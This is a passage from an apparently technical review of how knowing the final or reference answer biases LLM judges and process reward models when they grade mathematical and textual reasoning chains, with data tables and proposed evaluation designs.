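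| Source of the labels | Labelled chains | Best-of-8 accuracy | PROCESSBENCH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A larger model acting as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The order reverses between the two tests. The best-of-8 column is weak evidence for any ranking because the differences are small and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2. The differences on PROCESSBENCH are large, and the human labels gave the best result there with less than a third of the data.

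Zhang and colleagues then kept only the chains for which Monte Carlo labelling and the model judge agreed on where the first error occurred. About 40% of the data remained, and a model trained on it did about as well on PROCESSBENCH as one trained on all the judge's labels. Training on a larger filtered dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 to 73.5.

Their figures also show how much each model depends on the final answer. PROCESSBENCH has 521 flawed chains with correct answers and 1,700 with wrong answers. The paper reports accuracy on the first group separately, and subtracting those cases from the totals gives accuracy on the second. The table averages the three harder problem sets and omits GSM8K because it has only seven flawed chains with correct answers.

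| Training labels | First error located, answer correct | First error located, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (the Math-Shepherd dataset) | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Human | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Monte Carlo filtered by a model judge | 57.5% | 60.3% |

The model trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels found few errors overall, and fewer than half as many when the final answer was correct as when it was wrong. Whether the answer was correct made little difference for the other two models. We would expect this pattern if Monte Carlo labels train a model to follow the answer, but the size of the gap varies. The original Math-Shepherd model located 13.7% of the errors in solutions with correct answers and 16.1% of those in solutions with wrong answers.

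The filtered model's small gap does not extend to every kind of flaw either. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, the same process reward model missed about a third of the planted flaws behind correct answers, possibly because the filter discards misleading examples without correcting them. Monte Carlo labelling usually passes a flawed chain that ends in a correct answer. If the judge flags that chain, the two disagree and the filter drops the chain. As a result, the model trains on few flawed chains that have correct answers and are labelled as flawed.

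Step labels are still needed in more recent work. In the comparison reported in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the Qwen team's model, trained with large-scale step supervision, had the best overall result.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) removes reference answers from the labelling. The method inserts a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the error, then measures the probability a language model assigns to those signs. It scores several chains together and trains a reward model to propose the most probable error positions. The average F1 on PROCESSBENCH was about 48, up from about 37 when the same language model judged each chain separately. Monte Carlo labels gave a lower score of 40.1,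 although the underlying models differ. The language model may still have worked out some answers itself, as answer-blind judges do.

### What the human annotators saw

The human labels in these comparisons come from PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 chains for problems from MATH. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong one. They had no worked solutions, but they had the reference answers. A screenshot of the labelling page shows "Answer: 14" after the problem.

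Zheng and colleagues gave the PROCESSBENCH annotators even more help, providing both reference answers and worked solutions. Both sets of labels therefore come from annotators who had access to the correct answers.

The answer also influenced which chains the annotators of PRM800K saw. Lightman and colleagues selected chains that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in wrong answers, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. A labeller who compared the chain's answer with the correct one would know to look for an error. The labeller would have no such warning for a flawed chain with a correct answer, and the selection made those chains rarer.

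In PROCESSBENCH, every chain with a wrong final answer counts as flawed, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the few such chains in which annotators found no error. This fixes half of the 3,400 verdicts in advance, although the annotators still had to locate the error. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all chains because no three of up to five annotators agreed on a label. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the chains labelled clean but only 47.8% of those labelled flawed.

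The annotators knew the answer and still marked an error in 31% of the chains that ended correctly, but knowing it may have made them miss other errors. If the annotators of both datasets were lenient towards chains with correct answers, a model trained on PRM800K could learn this leniency and PROCESSBENCH would not penalise it. Detecting this leniency would require annotators who cannot see the answer.

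### Step scores that predict the final answer

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a process reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. Training on Monte Carlo labels produces a value model, even when developers use it as a process reward model.

By the last step, a chain has usually stated its answer, so continuing it changes nothing, and the Monte Carlo label depends only on whether that answer matches the reference. When Wang and colleagues rank chains with their Math-Shepherd model, they score each chain by its lowest step score. A model that has learned its labels well will give a low score to the last step of a chain with a wrong answer, so the chain ranks low even if the model failed to give a low score to the step that caused the error.

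Four publicly available process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of chains. In an eight-step chain, a random choice would pick the final step 12.5% of the time. Some final steps do contain the first error, so this does not prove that the models ignored the reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels were best at choosing chains when only the last step's score was used, while models trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of all the scores.

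Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, deliberately trains a reward model for this kind of prediction, so that its score at every point in a response predicts its final score. Nikulkov notes that the score reflects the expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the text so far. A version trained on mathematical chains, with labels only for the final answer, averaged an F1 of 44.9 on PROCESSBENCH. A model trained on step labels scored 78.3, but it was also nine times larger.

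Training a judge on labels derived from final answers can therefore inflate its scores even when it isn't shown the answer. For example, a process reward model that recognises 1/4 as the likely answer to 16/64 may give a high score to the invalid step of cancelling the sixes. Comparing its scores with and without the reference answer could miss this inflation, as it could for judges that solve the problem themselves.

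### Requiring both a correct answer and a sound chain

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often reduces the verdict on a whole chain to its final answer, giving a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this still improves the reasoning. Suppose that a share *q* of a solver's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the correct answer with probability α and flawed ones with probability β. With many samples per question, the average training signal is

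Sound chains: (1 − *q*)(α − β)/σ

Flawed chains: −*q*(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours sound chains as long as α is larger than β. If the flawed chains all cancel the sixes in 16/64, β is 1 and training has no reason to prefer a valid method.

The usual measure of progress is Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts has the correct answer. Earlier work had found that a model trained this way does better than its untrained version on one attempt, but that the untrained version catches up when both get many attempts. This suggested that training only made existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's correct answers came from flawed chains, so they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain is also judged correct. If *C* of *G* attempts have correct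 answers, and *D* of those also have chains judged correct,

Pass@K = 1 − (*G* − *C* choose *K*) / (*G* choose *K*)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (*G* − *D* choose *K*) / (*G* choose *K*)

With 10 attempts, 4 correct answers and 1 approved chain, Pass@3 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B verifies the chains without seeing the reference answer. Its prompt contains only the problem and the solution, with an instruction to report errors "even if the final answer is correct". A separate check compares the final answer with the reference.

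On the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained counterpart on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and training did not improve results on a set with many physics questions. In one AIME problem, the untrained model had to find a limit on the length of a rhombus's diagonal. It assumed the rhombus was a square and put the centre in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480.

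A verifier that passed every chain would make CoT-Pass@K equal to Pass@K, and the gap would disappear. Even slight leniency matters when the model makes many attempts. Suppose the untrained model reaches the correct answer 20 times in 1,024 attempts, always by flawed reasoning, and the verifier passes each flawed chain with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

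Wen and colleagues ran the verifier three times on each chain and also reported results that counted a chain as correct only if all three verdicts were positive. If the verdicts were independent, this stricter rule would cut the chance of passing a flawed chain to 0.001 and the 88% figure to 2%. But a verifier that confirms the answer by solving the problem itself may make the same mistake all three times.

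Equal leniency towards both models would tend to hide the gap, so it can't easily explain the result. The gap could arise, however, if the verifier is more lenient with the trained model's reasoning, or if it marks the untrained model's chains as incomplete when they are merely brief. The researchers checked difficult cases by hand, but concentrated on the untrained model's flawed chains. Measuring the verifier's error rate separately for each model would show whether it treats them differently.

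When the researchers repeated the training, the model's answer accuracy was close to 100% on most of the easier training questions after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its chains with correct answers still failed verification. Nearly all chains for those questions then earn a reward of 1, so the reward can no longer be used to separate sound chains from flawed ones.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) uses the name "CoT-Pass@1" for a metric that checks only whether a chain leads to the correct answer, not whether the chain is valid. A small model rewarded for matching reference steps had the highest score, 0.64, up from 0.33 before training. But on a sample of 45 questions, the share of its chains that were valid fell from 56% to 22%.

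## Should a judge use the answer at all?

A judge can be right to change its verdict on a step because of the final answer. Sound chains reach the correct answer more often than flawed ones, so a judge that learns the answer is correct should consider an error less likely. Yeadon and colleagues accept that this adjustment can be rational when the judge has good reason to trust the reference answer.

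### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

In the physics experiment, 107 of the 237 chains (45%) contain an error. Of the 154 chains with correct answers, 24 (16%) contain one. A judge with no knowledge of physics should therefore lower its estimate of the chance of an error from 45% to 16% when it is told that the answer is correct.

Write *f* for the share of chains that are flawed, β for the share of flawed chains that reach the correct answer, and α for the share of sound chains that do. Bayes' rule gives

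P(flawed | correct answer) = *f*β / [*f*β + (1 − *f*)α]

For the physics chains, *f* is 107/237, β is 24/107 and α is 1, and the result is 24/154.

A judge also gets evidence from reading the steps. The strength of a flag is the share of flawed chains the judge flags, divided by the share of clean chains it flags. Multiplying the odds of an error by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. Before anyone knows whether the answer is correct, the odds of an error are 107 to 130, or 0.82. Once the answer is known to be correct, they are 24 to 130, or 0.18. The table applies this to two of the physics judges, using their results without the reference answer.

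| Judge that has flagged a chain | Strength of the flag | Chance of an error, answer unknown | Chance of an error, answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.1 | 47% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.6 | 94% | 77% |

Qwen3-32B flags clean chains almost as often as flawed ones, so it should withdraw its flag when the answer turns out to be correct. Claude Fable 5 should usually keep its flag. This calculation assumes that Claude Fable 5 catches errors in chains that reach correct answers as often as it catches other errors. If it caught them half as often, its flags on chains with correct answers would still be right 63% of the time.

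How useful the answer is to a judge also depends on the kind of error. Each of the 83 chains with wrong answers must contain an error that affected the result, and 2 of the 154 chains with correct answers had a failure in the argument for the answer. Learning that the answer is correct therefore lowers the chance of such serious errors from 36% (85/237) to 1.3% (2/154). It is much weaker evidence about slips that leave the result unchanged, which appear in 22 of the 154 chains with correct answers.

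This partly justifies the judges' behavior in the swap test, where the prompt stated that a chain's wrong answer was correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these chains without a reference answer and 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. If a judge accepts the false answer as correct and finds an apparent error that would change the result, the odds that the error is real are (2 ÷ 130) × 18.6, or about 0.29, which is a 22% chance. Withdrawing a typical flag is then reasonable. But a judge can check some steps conclusively without such an estimate, such as a claim that 64 ÷ 16 equals 3, which is false whatever the reference answer is.

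### How often correct answers hide flawed steps

How much evidence a correct answer provides depends mostly on β, which is much higher in other collections of chains than in the physics set.

In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of four models looked for defects in chains that another model, nemotron-3-super, wrote for 2026 AIME problems. The panel flagged 877 of 1,920 chains, or 46%, almost the same share as in the physics set. But 505 of the flagged chains had correct answers, so β is 0.58, compared with 0.22 for physics. Learning that the answer is correct lowers the chance of a flagged defect only from 46% to 33%. Chains with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which the panel rated 0.17 fatal, while those with wrong answers averaged 4.86, of which it rated 2.31 fatal.

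Length probably explains part of the difference. These chains average about 154 steps, while the flawed physics chains typically have 10 to 13, and one bad step makes a chain count as flawed. Longer chains also give the panel more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one sound step in a thousand, it would flag about 14% of sound chains of that length. No human labels confirm the defects the panel reported, and panel members that worked out the answers themselves may have looked harder for defects in the chains that ended wrongly.

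Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, used human labels for chains that answer questions about a supplied text. A step is unfaithful if it contradicts the text or makes a claim that the text neither states nor implies. Among chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. Some unfaithful steps are true, such as a solver's statement that Paris is in France when the passage doesn't mention this, and such a step is unlikely to make the answer wrong. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions are not the main explanation, because the rate was slightly higher on questions about facts in several passages (51.6%) than on the logic questions from standardised exams (47.3%). The test set overrepresents difficult cases, because Pham and colleagues chose chains on which model judges had disagreed.

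The rates also differ because researchers disagree about whether a gap in the argument is an error. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers from a small model trained on answer-based rewards.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
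| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Producing the correct value after confused working | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

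Ignored preconditions, unproven assumptions and generalisations from a few cases make up 73 of the 131 flaws here. The physics annotators would have passed many of these, because they did not fault plausible claims for lacking support. Harmless errors are only 11% of the flaws here, but 92% (22 of 24) in the physics set. Correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning if the grade is meant to cover rigour as well as truth.

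Miracle steps also show how a solver can reach the correct answer without sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. If a solver can recall the answer, its flawed chains will end correctly almost as often as its sound ones, so a judge can infer little about the steps from the answer.

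They also tested stronger models on 32 questions where the small model's correct answers had all come with flawed reasoning. Flaws appeared in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions and in 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are high partly because of how they chose the questions. *EngTrace* (2025) reports arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of five models' correct answers to engineering problems. It checks only the displayed arithmetic, so a solution can misstate an engineering rule and still pass.

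Even a reliable average can be wrong for a particular question. In the school data that Imran and Bulathwela studied, one question asks for *A* in *A*/10 = 9/15. A pupil can get the correct answer, 6, by calculating 9 − 3, without understanding proportions. For questions like this or 16/64, a judge that applies the average rate will trust a correct answer too much.

### What a wrong reference answer does to the argument

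The argument also depends on the reference answer being right. The physics researchers corrected the faulty answers they found before showing them to the judges, but most people who use a test rely on its original answers.

Suppose that 16 in 99 reference answers are wrong, as before those corrections. Suppose also that these affect sound and flawed chains equally, and that no chain happens to match a wrong one. Applied to the 237 physics chains, this gives:

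| | Sound | Flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain matches the reference answer | 109 | 20 | 16% |
| Chain conflicts with the reference answer | 21 | 87 | 81% |

When a chain's answer matches the reference, the chance that the chain contains an error is still 16%. But a conflict no longer proves that the chain is flawed, because about one conflicting chain in five is sound. Wrong reference answers are therefore more likely to lower the scores of sound chains than to raise the scores of flawed ones, as long as solvers don't reproduce the wrong answers.

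Reference answers are sometimes wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of a widely used multiple-choice test, estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contained errors, but the rate varied widely by subject. In the virology sample, 57% of questions had some error and 33% had a wrong reference answer. Models gave some answers that matched wrong reference answers. This may mean that they had memorised the test, in which case a matching answer suggests recall more than reasoning.

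Harder tests seem to be less reliable, because fewer people can check them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the source of the physics questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revised and uncertain questions had wrong reference answers, since some revisions changed only the question or the worked solution, and many uncertain items may be fine.

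One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The task was to find the probability that the second model accepts a drafted word when the two models are identical. That probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the models' probabilities for the word, so the correct answer is exactly 1. The original reference answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two models' calculations. A judge shown that answer would have had to find fault with a correct derivation.

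On text-only items where the auditors changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 7.9% to 47.5%. Some of this gain may be circular, because the auditors used models' solutions as supporting evidence when they made corrections. Among the mathematics items that failed the first check, 65.9% of the worked solutions were invalid, compared with 36.8% of the final answers. A correct worked solution helps a judge more than a final answer alone, but it also contains more that can be wrong.

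Tests written by experts also contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The 42% covers errors of every kind, so the share of problems with wrong answers is unknown.

### Why a score that contains the answer adds little

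There is a strong objection to letting even a perfect reference answer influence a reasoning score. People usually report this score next to answer accuracy, and readers will assume the two are separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a judge uses the correct answer to lower its estimate of an error in a physics chain from 45% to 16%. A reader who sees this estimate and knows the answer is correct then lowers it again. The odds of an error fall from 0.18 to 0.18 × 0.22 = 0.04, or a 4% chance. The true figure is 16%, so counting the answer twice makes an error look about a quarter as likely as it is.

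A score like this can also rank solvers in the wrong order. Imagine two solvers that each write 100 chains. Solver A gets 60 correct answers, all by sound reasoning. Solver B gets 80, but half of them come from flawed chains. All the chains with wrong answers are flawed. Two judges grade them:

- The answer-blind judge passes 90% of sound chains and 30% of flawed ones.
- The answer-aware judge passes 95% of sound chains and no chains with wrong answers, but 70% of flawed chains with correct answers.

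| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 80 |
| Sound chains | 60 | 40 |
| Chains the answer-blind judge passes | 66 | 54 |
| Chains the answer-aware judge passes | 57 | 66 |

The answer-aware judge assesses 167 of the 200 chains correctly, compared with 160 for the answer-blind judge. If the only aim were to sort these chains into good and bad, the answer-aware judge would be the better choice. But it ranks solver B's reasoning above solver A's, as answer accuracy does, although A wrote 20 more sound chains. The answer-blind judge ranks the solvers correctly because its mistakes don't depend on their answers.

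In this example, as in the physics experiment, the answer-aware judge's advantage comes mainly from chains with wrong answers, which answer accuracy already identifies.

A model's answers can improve while its reasoning becomes less faithful. Pham and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards only for correct answers. Its answer score on questions about several passages rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the faithfulness of its steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one model judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Faithfulness also fell slightly for an 8-billion-parameter model but rose slightly for a 4-billion-parameter one. A judge that gave credit for correct answers could have reported better reasoning in all three models.

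### How people judge reasoning by its result

People have similar trouble ignoring a result. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with several possible outcomes. Some readers were also told which outcome had supposedly occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, and knowing it changed which facts they considered relevant. This effect is called hindsight bias, and it might similarly lead a judge that knows the answer to see a weak step as an obvious move towards that answer.

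Outcome bias affects how people judge the quality of a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), described medical decisions and gambles to students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each. The students had all the information the decision-maker had, so the outcome should have made no difference. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though most of those asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't.

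A judge of a reasoning chain is in a similar position because it can see every step. If it could check every step perfectly, knowing the final answer would not help it assess their validity. The Bayesian argument applies only because judges make mistakes, so a judge has less reason to rely on the answer the better it is at checking steps.

Belief bias, also called the content effect, is the closest match to the task. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as accepting inferences whose conclusions fit one's beliefs and rejecting the others, whether or not the inferences are valid. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard ran the classic experiments, reported in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), in which people judged whether conclusions followed from two premises.

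| Argument | Accepted when the conclusion was believable | Accepted when it was unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

Whether people believed the conclusion made a difference of 33 points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. One explanation is that people examine an argument closely only when they dislike its conclusion. Answer-aware judges may likewise search for a faulty step only when the final answer conflicts with the reference.

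The Bayesian defence is weaker here, because the task asks only whether the conclusion follows. Tests for language models now penalise the bias directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, balanced for validity and believability, that scores each system by

Score = accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + content effect)]

The formula heavily penalizes even a small dependence on believability. If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while one with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90.

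Researchers have also studied hindsight and outcome bias in models, though mostly outside the grading of reasoning. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions and found each bias in at least some of the models. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people.

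Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether chance outcomes affect the lessons that models write for later use. Each of 256 scenarios had two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other of 50% to 70%. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A scripted agent used one of the tools and, by chance, succeeded or failed.
2. A model wrote a lesson from that run.
3. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the last run, then chose a tool.

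When the better tool had failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse one 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note instead. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent, so part of it may have come from a reasonable inference that the better tool might have broken.

A flawed chain with a correct answer more closely resembles a lucky success with the worse tool, where the corresponding effect was only 0.2 percentage points. Although these models learned too much from bad luck, they learned hardly anything from good luck, so the experiment is weak evidence that a good result makes them approve of a bad process. They were also choosing a tool from clear statistics, which is much easier than checking a derivation.

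An instruction to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1%.

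## Designs that separate reasoning quality from answer correctness

In Nakayashiki's experiment, an instruction to ignore the result reduced its influence but did not remove it. Researchers can also change what the judge sees, or report its verdicts so that checking the answer is not mistaken for checking the steps.

### Withholding the reference answer

The simplest design leaves the reference answer out of the judge's prompt. Besides removing any harm from a wrong reference, this can make rankings of solvers more trustworthy. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, studied when an imperfect judge still ranks solvers correctly. Suppose the judge only passes or flags each chain. If a share *q* of a solver's chains are sound, and the judge passes a share *u* of sound chains and *v* of flawed ones, then

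Pass rate = *qu* + (1 − *q*)*v*

If the judge passes sound chains at a higher rate (*u*) than flawed ones (*v*), and both rates are the same for every solver, the solver with the larger share of sound chains gets the higher pass rate, even if the judge is poor. This is not guaranteed with three or more grades. A verdict of sound or flawed is therefore safer than a score from 1 to 5 when nobody knows how good the judge is.

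In the earlier example of solvers A and B, the answer-aware judge broke the condition. It passed none of A's 40 flawed chains but 28 of B's 60, because many of B's flawed chains had correct answers. The answer-blind judge passed 30% of each solver's flawed chains. A judge that works out the answer itself can break the condition in the same way, so withholding the answer makes a fair ranking more likely but does not guarantee it.

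Withholding the correct answer deprives weak judges of help they may need. Tu and colleagues argue that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to grade the reasoning reliably, since both tasks draw on the same knowledge. A marking scheme would help such a judge, but it often reveals the answer. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a prompt for explicit comparison with a reference answer was the most consistent of those tested on competition mathematics, and ranked in the top three for all five models. However, the study measured agreement with human grades, which a judge can improve by spotting wrong answers without getting better at finding flawed reasoning behind correct ones.

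### Recording a verdict before revealing the answer

Another option is to record an answer-blind verdict first, then reveal the answer and invite a revision. Subtracting the result of the reconsideration control, which reveals nothing, isolates the effect of the answer:

Effect of the answer = share of flags withdrawn after the reveal − share withdrawn in the control

If a judge withdraws 40% of its flags after the reveal and 15% in the control, the answer accounts for 25 points.

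This design needs three calls per chain and can run short of data. A judge can withdraw a flag only from a chain it flagged at first, and can add one only to a chain it passed. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had at first passed only one flawed chain with a correct answer, so only that one could gain a flag. Judges also raised more false alarms when the answer was revealed late, passing 70.5% of clean chains, compared with 75.7% when they saw it from the start.

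### Reporting chains with right and wrong answers separately

Splitting the results by whether the final answer is correct requires no extra model calls. A useful report gives the share of chains the judge flags in each of three groups (chains with wrong answers, flawed chains with correct answers, and sound chains), along with how accurately the judge locates the first error.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* uses an answer-aware judge to grade reasoning chains on four qualities. Three of them (faithfulness, coherence and utility) had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Good chains may do well on all three, or the judge may base all three grades on a single impression that includes the answer. Recomputing the correlations using only chains with correct answers would show how much of the agreement comes from the answer.

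The split still compares chains with different errors. The designs below deal with this by changing one thing about a chain or its prompt.

### Removing or changing the answer in the chain

A judge that isn't shown the correct answer still sees the solver's own answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes a way to hide that answer. A model replaces every expression equivalent to it with a blank, including versions in words or with units, but leaves simple restatements of the question unchanged.

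Deleting every mention of the answer can remove too much. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) points out that a chain may mention the answer as one candidate before settling on it, so it removes only statements that explicitly link the answer to the question. It does this once for the reference answer and once for the solver's own answer, since the two may differ.

A judge can sometimes infer a hidden answer from the rest of the chain. If the chain says that the sixes in 16/64 cancel, for example, the judge can fill in 1/4. Leakage-adjusted metrics addressed a similar problem in short explanations by testing whether an observer could guess the answer. The judge may also mistake the blank for a gap in the argument, so a fair control would blank out a detail in the same chain that the argument doesn't depend on.

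Changing the answer is easier. Adding 1 to the answer reversed between half and seven-eighths of the lenient verdicts in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. The changed line is itself an error, so researchers should count only the rejections that name the original flaw.

### Hiding the later steps

Judging one step at a time goes further, because the judge cannot see the later steps. Yeadon and colleagues tested this without giving the judge the reference answer. For each step *k*, they showed the judge the problem and steps 1 to *k*, told it to assume the earlier steps had already been checked, and asked whether step *k* introduced the first error. If the judge flagged any step, they flagged the whole chain and took the earliest flagged step as the location of the error.

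| Average of eight judges, no reference answer | Whole chain | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First-error localisation | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Flawed chains missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

All three results were worse. One danger of this design is that false alarms add up with length. If a judge wrongly flags each sound step with probability *r*, independently of the others, then for a clean chain of *n* steps

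P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is 3%, the judge flags 26% of clean 10-step chains and 99% of clean 154-step chains. The AIME chains described earlier average 154 steps. To limit false alarms to 10% of clean chains, *r* would have to be about 1% for 10 steps and 0.07% for 154.

The judges differed widely in how often they passed clean chains. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only 17.8%. If each clean chain had 10 steps, this would correspond to false-alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step.

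The average score seems to have dropped mainly because judges missed more errors, not because they raised more false alarms. They missed 42.2% of flawed chains, and their balanced accuracy of 0.614 implies that they passed about 65% of clean chains, almost the same share as when they saw whole chains. The physics chains are short, and the judges may have been more cautious about flagging single steps.

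Yeadon and colleagues note that the scores rise as the conclusion becomes more available and more reliable. They are lowest with no conclusion, higher with the solver's own, and highest with a certified answer. Judges' reliance on the conclusion could explain this. But later steps can also expose an earlier mistake, for example by contradicting it, and the instruction to trust earlier steps gives the judge only one chance to catch each error. Showing the whole chain except its conclusion, in a single call, would better isolate the conclusion's effect.

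A 12-step chain also needs 12 calls instead of one. The extra calls are easiest to justify when the judge has to stop a solver before it reaches a final answer.

### Swapping the supplied answer

The swap test doesn't require anyone to write new chains or label more steps. For a clean chain, however, it needs a wrong answer that another solver gave to the same question, and Yeadon and colleagues could find one for only 50 of their 130 clean chains. They chose the comparisons before collecting any verdicts, so they could not pick the most striking ones afterwards.

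The drop in flags on chains with wrong answers varied widely around the average, from 20 points for one judge to 82 for another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drop and kept flagging most chains regardless of the prompt.

A judge that ignored the supplied answer would show no effect but might still miss every error, so the test needs to be paired with a measure of how accurately the judge finds errors.

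### Crossing sound and flawed steps with right and wrong answers

Planting flaws in correct solutions produces many flawed chains with correct answers. Sun and colleagues made 1,001 for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compared with the 24 that occurred naturally in the physics set. They built the control solutions from the same pool of problems, so harder problems cannot explain the difference in grades. They also kept participants in the human study from grading solutions to problems they had just solved.

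Reasoning chains with sound steps and a wrong answer are missing, and researchers can create them only by altering the chain's last line or the reference answer.

Planted flaws may also differ from real ones. To get circular solutions, Sun and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash for a confident, verbose, academic tone, which produced inventions such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". That style may have made the flaw easier to catch. Natural errors avoid this problem, but they are rarer and experts have to label them.

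### Whether instructions are enough

A warning in the prompt is easy to add, so it would be the best remedy if it worked. Yeadon and colleagues put their bluntest warning in the prompt with the unverified answer: "agreement with the proposed answer is NOT evidence that the reasoning is sound." Judges still flagged slightly fewer of the 24 flawed chains with correct answers, about 49% compared with 52% when they weren't shown the answer. With the certified answer and a milder warning, they flagged 44%. Judges never saw an answer without a warning, so the warnings may have helped, but they did not stop judges from following false certificates in the swap test.

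Sun and colleagues gave four open models a "Crucial Rule" to mark a solution incorrect if its reasoning had gaps or invalid steps, even when its final answer was right. All four were still much worse at judging flawed solutions with correct answers.

Kuai and colleagues use separate rubrics for the answer and the reasoning, and tell the judge to grade how well the model reasons, not simply whether it is correct. However, the judge still sees the answer while it grades the reasoning.

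The most careful test of a warning is in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges can ignore a different source of bias, an earlier score. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was actually random and always below 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower grades, by as much as 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

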